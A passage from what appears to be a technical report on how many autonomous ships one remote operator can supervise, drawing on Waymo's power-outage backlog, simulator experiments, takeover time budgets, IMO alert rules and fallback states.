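City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). More than 60 cars needed human help to move out of the way (Los Angeles Times, *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, 2026). Waymo acknowledged to a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, but only in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

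The backlog also slowed Waymo's response to people trying to deal with the stalled cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, in a call that KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) dates to the evening of the power cut. Something similar could happen at a remote operations centre if coastguards, pilots and other ships all tried to reach operators who were already busy with the fleet.

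Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate completely, because Waymo had chosen to make the software ask for confirmation. But the danger came from the number of cars that needed an answer on the same evening, since an individual request was harmless.

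Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) has since disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. This is one agent for about 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. If all the cars were driving, the agents would fall behind once each car needed more than 1.4 minutes of help per hour on average. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* puts the fleet at over 3,800 cars but repeats Waymo's figure of 70 agents.

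Nobody outside the company can calculate the cars' neglect time from this ratio. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

The ratio is also not evidence that one person could supervise 43 ships, because Waymo's agents answer questions from the cars and do not monitor them continuously, while a ship's operators may have to watch its surroundings and take over the steering. A car can also stop within seconds. Even so, the stopped cars blocked roads, and several ships holding position in a busy channel could cause a similar obstruction.

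### Comparing the remedies

A remote operations centre can shorten the waits by changing how many operators it has, how they share the vessels, or how much attention the vessels need. The table applies some of these changes to twelve vessels from the example. The third column gives the chance that more vessels need help at once than their operators can handle, assuming each vessel needs help independently of the others. The last column shows the effect of one event that hits all twelve.

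| Arrangement | Operators | Chance that some vessel is waiting | Longest wait if all twelve need help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator for all twelve | 1 | 26% | 110 minutes |
| Six vessels each | 2 | 16% | 50 minutes |
| Three vessels each | 4 | 8% | 20 minutes |
| Two operators share all twelve | 2 | 7% | 50 minutes |
| Three operators share all twelve | 3 | 1% | 30 minutes |
| Two share, neglect time doubled | 2 | 1% | 50 minutes |
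| Two share, interaction time halved | 2 | 1% | 25 minutes |

Giving each operator fewer vessels is the simplest remedy and helps in both situations, but it gives up much of the saving that remote supervision is meant to bring. An operator with three vessels would be busy only a quarter of the time and might struggle to stay attentive for the rest of the shift. A company could let operators cover six vessels in open water and three near port, but it would need more people on duty at busy times.

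**Longer neglect time.** Better software can handle more situations without help. Doubling the neglect time to 220 minutes raises the basic fan-out from 12 to 23, but it doesn't help in the fog unless the new software can also cope with fog. Waymo addressed the cause of its backlog by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. After such a change, a person no longer checks some decisions, so the company has to be confident that the software makes them well.

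Olsen and Goodrich warn of other drawbacks. A slower robot goes longer before it needs help, but it also takes longer to finish the job, which for a cargo ship would mean fewer voyages. More capable software may require more elaborate instructions, and the time engineers spend improving it also counts as human time spent on the vessel, even if they never operate it.

**Shorter interaction time.** Cutting each interaction from 10 minutes to 5 also raises the fan-out to 23, and it halves the wait when every ship calls at once. Olsen and Goodrich regard shortening interactions as the main task for designers of the controls. Porathe proposes a display that opens with an alarm, explains the situation and the software's plan, and counts down to when the software will act by itself. The display would save time only if the software had diagnosed the problem correctly; otherwise, the operator would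 start with the wrong information.

**Staggered port calls.** Arrivals and departures need a lot of attention but are predictable. If berthing takes 30 minutes of an operator's direct control and two ships arrive together, one has to wait outside the port for half an hour. Planning the arrivals 30 minutes apart avoids this. But the later ship may miss its berth, the tide or the dockworkers who were due to unload it, and any delay can disrupt its next port calls. Staggering does little to help with unplanned events, although a centre could delay departures when it expects fog. During the power cut, Waymo paused its service in the area and returned its cars to their depots in waves.

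The operator on watch may be the wrong person to rearrange the timetable. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the software highlighted busy periods and suggested moving a task to relieve them, but following a suggestion sometimes created another conflict. The participants became so absorbed in improving the timetable that they lost track of the drones. In the harder sessions, the drones waited longer in queues than they did when the software only displayed the timetable. If someone else did the planning, the operator would avoid this distraction, but this would require extra staff.

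Two operators who share twelve vessels leave a vessel waiting 7% of the time, compared with 16% if each has their own six, because a free operator can help any vessel instead of sitting idle while a colleague has a queue. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a paper in NASA's technical reports collection, examines a similar arrangement in which a team of pilots manages a larger number of remotely piloted aircraft. The pilots have to switch between aircraft as well as between tasks.

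Switching between ships could cancel the benefit of pooling operators. If operators need 15 minutes per interaction instead of 10 because they know each ship less well, the chance that a vessel is waiting rises from 7% to 17%, which is slightly worse than giving each operator six vessels of their own. Everyone in the pool would also need to know how every ship handles, and somebody would have to decide who takes which call.

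In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2013) ask whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. The table is based on the assumption that it does. If two operators spend a minute agreeing who will help a ship, or both start on the same one, the real waits will be longer than the table shows.

The pool of operators also has to cover the vessels that an operator stops supervising to take control of another. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), which tested remote help for cars, relays the question of how many additional operators a centre needs when one person takes over a single vehicle. If an operator with six ships has to steer one by hand, colleagues must supervise the other five. They can do this easily on a quiet day, but not if they have all taken over ships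 of their own.

Sharing makes no difference to the longest wait when all twelve ships need help together. To reach every ship within 15 minutes, the centre would need six operators, because each can reach only two in that time. Paying six people to sit at the screens all year for a few foggy days would use up most of the saving. A cheaper option would be to keep two or three on watch and have the others do different work, such as planning voyages or maintenance. The others would have to be qualified to take over, able to drop that work at once, and close enough to be at the controls before the time budget ran out.

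## What experiments with several vessels found

The fan-out formula assumes that interactions do not take longer as the fleet grows. Olsen and Goodrich doubted this for ground robots. Researchers test the assumption for ships by giving some people one vessel and others three or six, then staging an incident. Such studies are scarce. A human factors review led by Saghafian screened articles from 2013 to 2023 and kept 223, of which only 15 concerned shipping.

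### One ferry or three in a busy canal

In the most informative experiment, 32 people at NTNU's Shore Control Lab supervised simulated vessels and had to step in when the automation reached its limits (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*). *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same experiment, since the participants and most of the settings match, and it describes the set-up in more detail. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

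Sixteen of the participants were licensed navigators who worked on ferries along the Norwegian coast. Eleven of them held the highest class of certificate, which covers ships of any size. The other sixteen participants regularly played video games. All 32 supervised a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim.

Each test began with the ferry crossing back and forth by itself. When another boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. Stopping put the ferry in the path of a second boat. The software could avoid one boat but not two, so the participant had to switch to manual control and move the ferry out of the way with a joystick.

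The researchers set the time available by choosing where the second boat started. It travelled at about 5 knots, so it set off roughly 50 metres away to allow 20 seconds and 150 metres away to allow 60. Every participant intervened twice, first when the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and then when they had to detect the problem without help.

The table lists the conditions that Cheng and colleagues compared and how each affected the takeover.

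| Condition | Settings compared | Effect on the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | 60 or 20 seconds | Largest effect |
| Complexity | One ferry and fewer than ten other boats, or three ferries and fifteen other boats | Second largest |
| Request from the software to take over | Given or not given | Smaller, but significant |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | None by itself, some in combination with the time to act |
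| Background | Navigator or gamer | No significant effect |

Veitch and colleagues likewise found that people performed worse when they supervised three vessels and when they had less time, and also when they had no decision support system. Monitoring for half an hour bored participants more than monitoring for five minutes, but this had only minor effects on their performance.

Thirteen sessions ended in a collision, ten before the participant had taken control and three afterwards. If these came from all 64 interventions, about one in five interventions failed. For the condition with three ferries, Cheng and colleagues estimate a 31% chance that the operator takes over too late and a 15% chance of a collision after the takeover.

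These percentages are rough because they are based on only 64 interventions. They come from a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links each combination of conditions to the chance of each outcome. The three conditions that had a clear effect make eight combinations. If the interventions were spread evenly, each combination would have eight, and one more collision among those eight would raise the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points.

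#### Why three ferries were harder

Participants with one ferry could keep it in the main view the whole time. Those with three had to switch the main view between ferries, check a small map of each and decide which one needed attention.

Suppose an operator looks at each of three ferries in turn for eight seconds. If a boat sets off towards the first ferry just after the operator has moved on, 16 seconds pass before they look at that ferry again. If they had 60 seconds to act, 44 remain, but if they had 20, only four remain. The number of vessels should therefore matter most when time is short, unless an alarm shows the operator where to look.

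However, the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries, because the participants who had three also had more traffic to watch. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to include one ferry in heavy traffic and three in light traffic. The scenario also put one ferry in danger, so it tested whether participants could find and rescue that ferry, but did not measure how long a second one would have waited.

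#### Boredom and experience

The results can't rule out an important effect of boredom, because the researchers told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear any request to take over. The analysis then left out failures to watch the screens or notice an alarm. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, most of the waiting occurred because people had not noticed that a drone needed their attention.

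The order of the two interventions may also have helped. Participants had already dealt with one problem by the time they had to detect one themselves, so they were probably more watchful than an operator who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks.

The comparison of gamers and navigators also tested only a narrow task. Both groups brought useful skills and neither did better overall, but they only had to steer a small ferry around two boats for about a minute. They did not have to plan a voyage, talk to a pilot by radio or judge what a tanker's officer was about to do. The result therefore gives little reason to reject Jung and colleagues' conclusion that remote operators need a seafarer's qualifications.

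The findings apply most directly to small ferries in sheltered water. The operator of a cargo ship usually has minutes to respond on the open sea, but in a narrow channel may have no more time than the participants in Trondheim.

### Workload and awareness

*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) reports two simulator studies of how demanding gamers and navigators found it to supervise more ships. The results indicate that workload is higher with three ships than with one. Two of the four authors work for Kongsberg Maritime, which has a commercial interest in operators who can cover several ships, so company bias is unlikely to explain this finding.

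A higher workload is not always worse, because a second or third ship could help an under-occupied operator stay attentive. Kaarstad and colleagues measured how heavy the workload felt, so their results don't show at what point extra ships stop helping and start to cause mistakes.

They also found that display design affected how well navigators understood the situation, and that some designs were particularly hard for novices. The gamers in Trondheim may have kept up with the navigators partly because the interface suited them.

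*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019), a master's thesis from Leiden University, tested the first version of a shore control centre at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men with some experience of navigation each supervised one, three or six vessels through four scenarios, three of which included a staged incident. Arholm recorded reaction times, eye movements and how close the vessels came to other traffic, and asked the participants to rate their workload and situational awareness.

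Participants supervising three or six vessels reported higher workload and lower awareness than those supervising one. Arholm concluded that the system did not support awareness of more than one vessel.

With so few people, only a very large difference between groups would be statistically significant. If the three groups were as equal in size as possible, two had four members and one had five. Suppose that four people supervised one vessel each and five people supervised six each. Comparing everyone in the first group with everyone in the second gives 20 pairs. In a standard rank test at the 5% level, the difference would be significant only if the person with one vessel scored better in at least 19 of them. One unusually able participant in the six-vessel group could hide a real effect. The men were between 21 and 72 years old, so large differences in ability were likely.

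Another weakness of self-ratings is that they may partly reflect people's confidence. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a comparison between a common situational awareness questionnaire, which Arholm adapted, and a test that paused the task and asked people what was happening. The questionnaire scores were more closely related to people's confidence than the test scores were. Participants with six vessels may have felt less aware because they knew there was more to keep track of. They may also have missed things without knowing it, which a questionnaire would not detect.

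The thesis is therefore weak evidence for any particular limit. As in the other two studies, though, difficulty already rose between one vessel and three, well below the twelve that the basic fan-out formula gave in the earlier example.

### Where the figure of six ships came from

In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype of the MUNIN project's control centre. They present six ships per operator as a design requirement. The workstation had six dashboards, one for each ship. Each dashboard had nine panels for different groups of information, and each panel had a flag that turned yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. The operator therefore had 54 flags to watch, as well as a sea chart, a weather chart and a display of the selected ship's movements.

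The MUNIN project examined a favourable case, an uncrewed bulk carrier on a long ocean voyage. The ship would follow its plan and signal for help if it could not correct a problem. An operator who needed support could ask a supervisor to bring in a captain or an engineer, and difficult manoeuvres would be controlled from a separate room.

Four master mariners and one ship's engineer tried the system over two days. The scenarios included two engine faults, a ship that broke the collision regulations, heavy weather, and an approach to port through a channel. The researchers observed the participants, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them after each scenario. They did not repeat the scenarios with fewer ships, so the trials do not compare supervising six ships with supervising any other number.

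In the trials, one operator missed an alarm while handling several tasks at once. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Others found that alarms came too late for them to react properly. The prototype may have caused some of these problems, since parts of the interface malfunctioned and participants had only about two hours to learn how it worked.

According to Arholm, MUNIN expected an operator to monitor each of six ships actively for five minutes in turn, then watch all six passively for half an hour. By repeating this routine, the operator would check each ship closely once an hour and spend half the time on active checks. This is below the 70% at which performance suffered in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, but it does not include time for incidents. Arholm adds that MUNIN's report does not explain how the project tested the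 number of ships or the routine, and that it marks the results as inconclusive.

A later experiment, *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, again used simulated cargo vessels but had only six participants. It suggested that operators could have trouble with a system even if all its parts were reliable. Neither experiment had enough participants to establish how many ships an operator could safely monitor.

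More recent plans for ferries give each operator fewer vessels. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited ferries and shore centres in the Nordic countries and gathered the views of 44 maritime professionals. In one plan they heard, two navigators and an engineer would supervise four to six vessels, so each navigator would have two or three, at most half of MUNIN's number. A lower number is reasonable for crossings of 10 to 30 minutes, because each ferry spends much more of its time near a berth than an ocean-going ship does. Nobody has yet shown that this plan works.

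### Carryover between vessels

An operator supervising several vessels can also mistakenly attribute information about one vessel to another, an error called carryover. Suppose the navigator supervises the *Sula*, whose stern thruster is out of order, and a sister ship whose stern thruster works normally. Having just used the sister ship's thruster to berth it, the navigator prepares to berth the *Sula* in a crosswind and counts on its thruster too. This can happen even if every display is correct and the navigator remembers every reading accurately, because they associate a reading with the wrong ship.

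This is different from sending a command to the wrong ship, when the navigator may understand both ships correctly but have the wrong one selected on the screen. Cheng and colleagues list commands to the wrong ship among possible errors taken from earlier research. A clear label on the controls might prevent this error, but it wouldn't help a navigator who has selected the right ship and remembers the wrong fact about it.

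Man and Persson report that the experienced mariners and experts they interviewed consistently identified carryover as a hidden danger. The ferries in their study would differ in route, battery charge, traffic and active alarms, and an operator would have to recall all of these after each switch. They credit the idea to a 2020 paper by Fan and colleagues.

The professionals interviewed consider carryover plausible, but the interviews don't show how often it happens. Neither the Trondheim experiment nor Arholm's study measured it. If a participant confused two vessels, the results would have shown only a late reaction or poor steering.

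Researchers could use a simulator to measure how often operators confuse one ship's condition with another's. They could give each of three ships a different fault, pause the simulation and ask which fault a particular ship has. Naming another ship's fault would suggest carryover, while naming a fault that none of the ships has would suggest forgetting. Some people would name another ship's fault by guessing, so the researchers would have to compare the results with the rate expected from chance. The same test could show whether sister ships, which look alike on the screen, are harder to keep apart than ships of different types.

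Until such figures exist, planners can't include carryover when they calculate fan-out. They can make carryover less likely, for example by showing a ship's defects every time an operator switches to that ship. Operators who share all the ships in a pool may be more prone to carryover than operators who each keep the same few, because each operator in the pool has more ships to remember.

### Drone pilots with up to 100 aircraft

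The results for ships seem hard to reconcile with those for delivery drones. Researchers from Oregon State University worked with Wing, a drone delivery company, to test pilots on Wing's simulator (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*). Each pilot completed two one-hour trials, the first with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and the second with 80 to 100.

Sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, from which the researchers estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked the pilots questions to test their awareness of the situation. In each trial the pilots had to watch for crewed aircraft flying near the drones, first one and later two, and respond to a change in weather.

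Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots' awareness was good to very good throughout. Adams and colleagues say the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

The study is too small to support this. Six pilots appear to have taken part, and with so few people the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean there was none. All of them flew the larger fleet second, so practice may have offset some of the extra work. They also knew roughly when the new weather report would arrive. The smallest fleet already had about 25 drones, so the study can't show the effect of going from one vehicle to three.

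The pilots' job is a more useful explanation for the result. Wing's drones handle most unexpected events without human help. The pilots spent most of their time looking at a display of crewed air traffic, and they were expected to pause operations in bad weather. A pilot can look at one map of the airspace and give one instruction to 100 drones almost as easily as to 25.

Some of a ship operator's work is similar. In ISO's terms, an order for the whole fleet to slow down in fog is strategic control, and giving it takes about the same effort however many ships there are. If the ships could deal with everything else themselves, an operator might cover a great many. But the operator in Trondheim had to understand one ferry's position and steer it, which can't be done for a whole fleet at once. The Wing study therefore supports a limited conclusion for shipping, that the number of vessels matters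 less than how often each needs individual attention.

Workload also depends on the type of vehicle. Wang and colleagues had 18 students and research staff monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone, one vehicle at a time. The participants reported less awareness and a higher workload with the drone. Danger could come from eight positions at ground level around the car and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. If the same person finds one drone harder to monitor than one car, we can't assume that a ratio of operators to vehicles found for either applies to ships, whose operators also have to think about depth, wind and a long stopping distance.

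### Four calls for help at once

None of the ship experiments described so far measured what happens when several vessels request help at the same moment. Colley and colleagues tested this with automated cars. Their 23 participants guided one to four simulated cars through roadworks that the cars could not handle alone. All the requests in a trial arrived together, and the participant had 120 seconds to resolve them.

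The participants tried three ways of guiding the cars. They drew the path with the mouse, placed a series of points for the car to follow, or chose between paths that the software offered. Each car had to travel 600 metres. The second column of the table gives the minimum number of inputs per car at the initial zoom level, and the other columns follow from it.

| Method | Inputs per car | Inputs for four cars | Time for each input |
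|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the path | 10 | 40 | 3 seconds |
| Placing points | 7 | 28 | 4 seconds |
| Choosing an offered path | 3 | 12 | 10 seconds |

The design of the controls mattered, even though participants could zoom out and so manage with fewer inputs. People resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the path, and they clearly preferred to choose one. Colley and colleagues conclude that handling several requests at once is feasible, though performance gets worse. Their software allowed up to seven requests, but they stopped at four because pilot tests had shown that four were already highly demanding.

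For ships, the closest equivalent to choosing a path is tactical control, in which the software plans a manoeuvre to meet the operator's conditions. The experiment suggests that an operator could help more ships in a sudden fog by approving plans than by steering each ship by hand, but only if the plans were good. The cars avoided collisions by themselves whatever path the participant chose, whereas a ship may need the operator's help precisely because its software can't find a safe way through the traffic.

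The participants also had no other work between requests, and the researchers left out the delay that a real data link would add. Colley and colleagues mention another project, HAVOC, where 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and assisted in five incidents. These monitors wanted more information about the truck's surroundings and were uncertain when it could drive itself again. A ship's operator with the same doubt would have to keep watching a ship that no longer needed help, and the other ships would wait longer for assistance.

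### From half an hour to a whole shift

The participants in Trondheim met their first incident after 5 or 30 minutes. At one incident every half hour, an operator would have 16 in an eight-hour shift. On a normal day, the navigator of the *Sula* goes three hours at a time without one. People watch more closely when they expect trouble, so the experiments probably overstate how quickly an operator would respond on an ordinary night.

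Other differences from real service could have made the task harder. Most participants were new to the controls, whereas a trained operator would know the ships and their usual routes. Many also worked alone. At one centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator monitors the fleet whenever a colleague is busy with a critical event on one vessel. Participants in their study thought this arrangement could be fragile with more ships.

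Real centres can also be more confusing than a simulator. The ferry operators in the Trondheim experiment had one clear emergency to deal with. One real centre had up to 13 screens at each workstation. Engineers on a hybrid ferry told Man and Persson that a loss of power could set off hundreds of alarms at once, and engineers on another estimated that nearly half their alarms were false.

The experiments are better at comparing conditions than at predicting how often operators will fail. To measure a difference with a few dozen participants, researchers have to make the task hard enough that many participants make mistakes. A company operating these vessels needs to know about rare mistakes. If operators failed in one intervention out of 100, 64 independent attempts would have a 53% chance of showing no failures. Even if all 64 attempts succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as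 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Researchers would need about 3,000 interventions without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that operators fail less than once in 1,000 interventions. At one intervention every half hour, this would take 1,500 hours in the simulator, or nearly 190 eight-hour shifts. Remote operations centres could add to the simulator data by recording every call for help, how many other ships the operator was supervising, and how long the ship waited.

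## What happens when a vessel needs help: alert, takeover and fallback

A takeover lasts from the alert to the operator's first effective action. It has to fit within the time budget, which runs out at the last moment when action can still prevent harm.

### One takeover, step by step

Suppose the *Sula* is sailing at 12 knots, or 0.2 nautical miles a minute, and a fishing boat has stopped across its route with nets in the water. The autonomous navigation system would normally steer around it, but the water is shallow on one side and a faster ship is overtaking on the other, so the system finds no route within its limits. It alerts the navigator, who is busy with another ship, when the *Sula* is 1.2 nautical miles from the boat.

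At this speed the *Sula* would reach the boat in six minutes. If it has to start turning at least 0.4 miles away, the last two minutes are of no use, which leaves a time budget of four minutes, or 240 seconds. The times in the table are invented.

| Step | Time taken | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The navigator notices the alert | 10 s | 10 s |
| Leaves the other ship and opens the *Sula*'s display | 20 s | 30 s |
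| Works out what is happening | 70 s | 100 s |
| Decides to turn and agrees this by radio with the overtaking ship | 50 s | 150 s |
| Takes control and orders the turn | 10 s | 160 s |

The navigator finishes with 80 seconds to spare, but this margin can easily disappear. If the software spends another minute searching for a solution before raising the alert, the time available falls to 180 seconds and the margin to 20. If the navigator cannot leave the other ship for 90 seconds, the takeover lasts 250 seconds and the turn comes too late.

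The ship can also gain time by slowing down. At 6 knots, the *Sula* would need eight minutes instead of four to reach the point where it has to turn. The real gain would be smaller because a ship takes a while to lose speed. Slowing down also makes the rudder less effective and may surprise the ship behind.

IMO does not say how many seconds or minutes count as "ample time" for a takeover, so a company has to work this out for each function and each part of the voyage.

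### How long shipmasters think they need

For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge of a conventional ship. To the master, such a ship runs by itself until the officer on watch calls for help. The master then has to find out what is wrong and take over, much as a remote operator would.

The masters estimated that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation took them 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances.

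| Call to the bridge | Time needed (average) | Time available (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

These figures suggest that masters usually have several minutes to spare. But the survey recorded what masters remembered and estimated. Nobody timed their responses or checked how long they really had before a collision or grounding. Some estimates were also longer than average. Nine masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, enough time for a container ship at 18 knots to cover 1.5 nautical miles. The longest estimate was 10 minutes, more than the average time available in the most stressful calls.

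A remote operator may be faster or slower than this. An operator already at the controls does not have to walk to the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies in which people already in the control room needed around 20 seconds or more, and the canal experiment in Trondheim gave participants only 20 or 60 seconds. But a master who arrives on the bridge can look out of the windows and ask the officer what has happened, while the operator of an uncrewed ship would have to begin with the alarms. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective, and 11 said the alarms did not help at all.

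None of the masters mentioned fire when asked for the usual reasons for a call, yet it came up among the most stressful ones. A designer who asks experienced officers only about their normal duties may therefore leave rare emergencies off the list of alerts.

### Alerts from several ships

Under Chapter 13 of IMO's MASS Code, a workstation that shows alerts from more than one ship should organize them by ship. The operator should also be able to delegate the alerts of selected ships to another workstation. For example, a colleague could handle alerts from the other ships while the navigator concentrates on the *Sula*.

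An abnormal condition that concerns more than one ship should count as an alarm, a class of alert that calls for immediate attention. If one ship loses its satellite position, a warning may be enough, because the ship can still find its position by radar. If four ships lose it within a minute, somebody may be jamming the signal, and the rest of the fleet could lose it too. An operator who saw only a warning in each ship's list might miss the connection. The software therefore has to compare the ships as well as sort their alerts, and the Code does not specify how it should tell a common cause from a coincidence.

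Other provisions are meant to limit the number of alerts. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, which should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. This standard is hard to meet, given the floods of alarms that ferry engineers described to Man and Persson.

Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence its alerts, although colleagues may see them on their own screens. This prevents people from silencing alarms they are not dealing with. The master should receive alerts at all times, so a master responsible for six ships would receive the alerts from all six, even if other people were handling them.

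The remote operations centre also needs alerts about its own failures. A power cut or software failure ashore can leave the operator looking at an old picture of a ship that seems to be sailing normally.

### Getting an operator back into the loop

*Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) sketches the screen an operator might see after an alarm. In the example, another ship is approaching from the port side. An orange border means the operator does not have to act. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge, and shrinking pie charts count down to the software's manoeuvre. The screen also shows the weather and visibility around the autonomous ship, partly because different collision rules apply in fog.

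The operator can accept the software's proposed manoeuvre or click on another route. This choice is useful when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as a turn that the other ship's captain has just announced by radio. For the *Sula*, a screen showing the fishing boat, the shallow water and the overtaking ship together could save much of the 70 seconds that the navigator spent working out the problem.

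Porathe asks whether a handover should allow "six seconds or six minutes", and answers that it depends on what the operator was doing beforehand. An operator who has been following the encounter may be able to step in within seconds, while one who has been busy with another ship probably needs minutes. Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels", each with a maximum response time. A manager would schedule different levels over a shift, mixing port entries with quieter ocean passages, and the software would adjust its behaviour to the operator's current level.

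Even for one ship, an operator's response time can greatly affect how early an alert must come. An operator who needs 30 seconds could still help the *Sula* if the alert came 0.5 miles from the fishing boat, but one who needs five minutes would have to receive it at 1.4 miles. With earlier alerts, though, more will concern problems that would have resolved without help, as when the fishing boat might have moved on anyway.

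In Porathe's view, the automation should never hand control of the ship to an unprepared operator. If the operator hasn't responded when the countdown ends, the ship must already have an action to carry out.

He also doubts that operators who seldom handle a ship could steer it entirely by hand. They might do better to set a heading and speed or drag a waypoint on the chart, and let the software control the rudder and engine. For emergencies he suggests a joystick with a button that suspends the automation. Turning the stick would change the heading, and tilting it would move the ship forwards, backwards or sideways. These are design proposals, and the paper reports no test of the screen, the readiness levels or the joystick.

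### Passing a ship to a colleague

When an operator cannot deal with a ship in time, a colleague may have to take over. The IMO wants a ship to be controlled from only one place at a time, and both the ship and the remote operations centre should show where that is. The ship should remain under control throughout the transfer.

These requirements are difficult to meet together. Nobody controls the ship if the navigator gives up control before the colleague is ready, and the two may give it conflicting orders if the colleague starts too early. One solution is for the navigator to keep control until the colleague confirms readiness, and for the software then to switch control in a single step. The new workstation must also receive all the necessary information about the ship. A transfer should be possible even when the first workstation or the whole centre has failed, so it cannot always depend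 on the navigator releasing the ship.

Transferring command takes longer because a new master should be aware of the situation and fully familiar with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility. The same applies to an operator who takes over a watch. This is reasonable at a change of shift but hard to achieve in an emergency.

Suppose the navigator opens the *Sula*'s display after 30 seconds, sees that the problem needs undivided attention, and spends another 30 seconds briefing a colleague. If the colleague then takes as long over the remaining steps as the navigator would have, the whole takeover lasts 190 seconds. That still fits the time budget of 240 seconds, but only if the colleague is free and already knows the *Sula*. Often the navigator would do better to keep the *Sula* and hand over the ships that are sailing normally, because a colleague has more time to get to know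 those.

The SEAMLESS project's plan for fleet management relies on a second crew when several ships have trouble at once. Keeping that crew in reserve would mean paying for two crews. But if the second crew was already supervising its own fleet in the same waters, it might be too busy to help, since a problem such as fog would probably affect both fleets.

If the second crew is busy, the first has to decide which ship to help while the others wait without help, possibly for a long time. In the earlier example of six ships that all call for help in fog, the last one waits 50 minutes. A ship that can wait safely for only 15 minutes would need help well before then.

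### Fallback states

A ship that leaves its operational envelope and enters a fallback state should notify its operators. IMO also expects designers to plan how the ship returns to normal operation. The company has to show that the fallback state will not make matters worse, and the procedure must be testable.

The table shows how the *Sula* would respond as its condition gets worse.

| Condition | Example | Response |
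|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | Salt spray covers the cameras | The ship continues on radar, within its envelope |
| Fallback state | The link to shore fails off the port | The ship anchors at a planned position |
| Beyond the fallback state | The anchor drags | A contingency plan begins, such as calling a tug |

Depending on the risk, a ship may need more than one fallback state available at any time, and these should be independent of each other. For example, holding position with the propellers and circling slowly would both fail if the engines stopped, so an anchor is a better second option if the ship can release it without main power. The IMO wants anchoring equipment to work automatically or by remote control during fallback and in emergencies.

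Some failures may leave the ship outside its envelope and unable to enter any fallback state. IMO lists this among the situations that should raise an alert, but by then much of the time available to respond may have passed.

### When the link fails or cannot be trusted

The connection between ship and shore should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity falls anyway, the system should send the most important data first. On the *Sula*, commands, alarms and the ship's position might still get through while the video freezes. The navigator would then know where the ship was but would find it harder to see a small boat ahead. IMO therefore wants companies to set connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage and monitor whether the link meets them.

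When the link fails completely, the ship may be unable to report to anyone that it has entered a fallback state, so the operator has to infer this from the loss of signal. A well-prepared operator would already know what the ship does next, for instance that the *Sula* anchors at a particular position, and could call the coastguard to warn other traffic.

A compromised link is in some ways more dangerous than a lost one because the ship continues to receive commands. If an intruder gains access to the remote operations centre, an order to turn towards a reef could look like any other. Chapter 12 of the MASS Code calls for early detection of such a breach and for a separate mechanism that can cut off communication and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre, unless someone can take control from another location, including on board.

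After an intrusion, a ship should not reconnect to the centre until somebody has confirmed that the centre is secure. The ship may therefore have to stay in its fallback state much longer than after an ordinary failure, when everyone wants the connection back as soon as possible. An intrusion could also force every ship connected to the centre into fallback at the same time, and the operators could not help any of them from their usual desks.

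### Why stopping is not always safe

A ship that stops its engines keeps moving with the wind and current, whereas a driverless car can brake and stand still. A ship drifting at 2 knots toward a reef one mile away runs aground in half an hour, before the operator in the fog example would reach the last of six ships.

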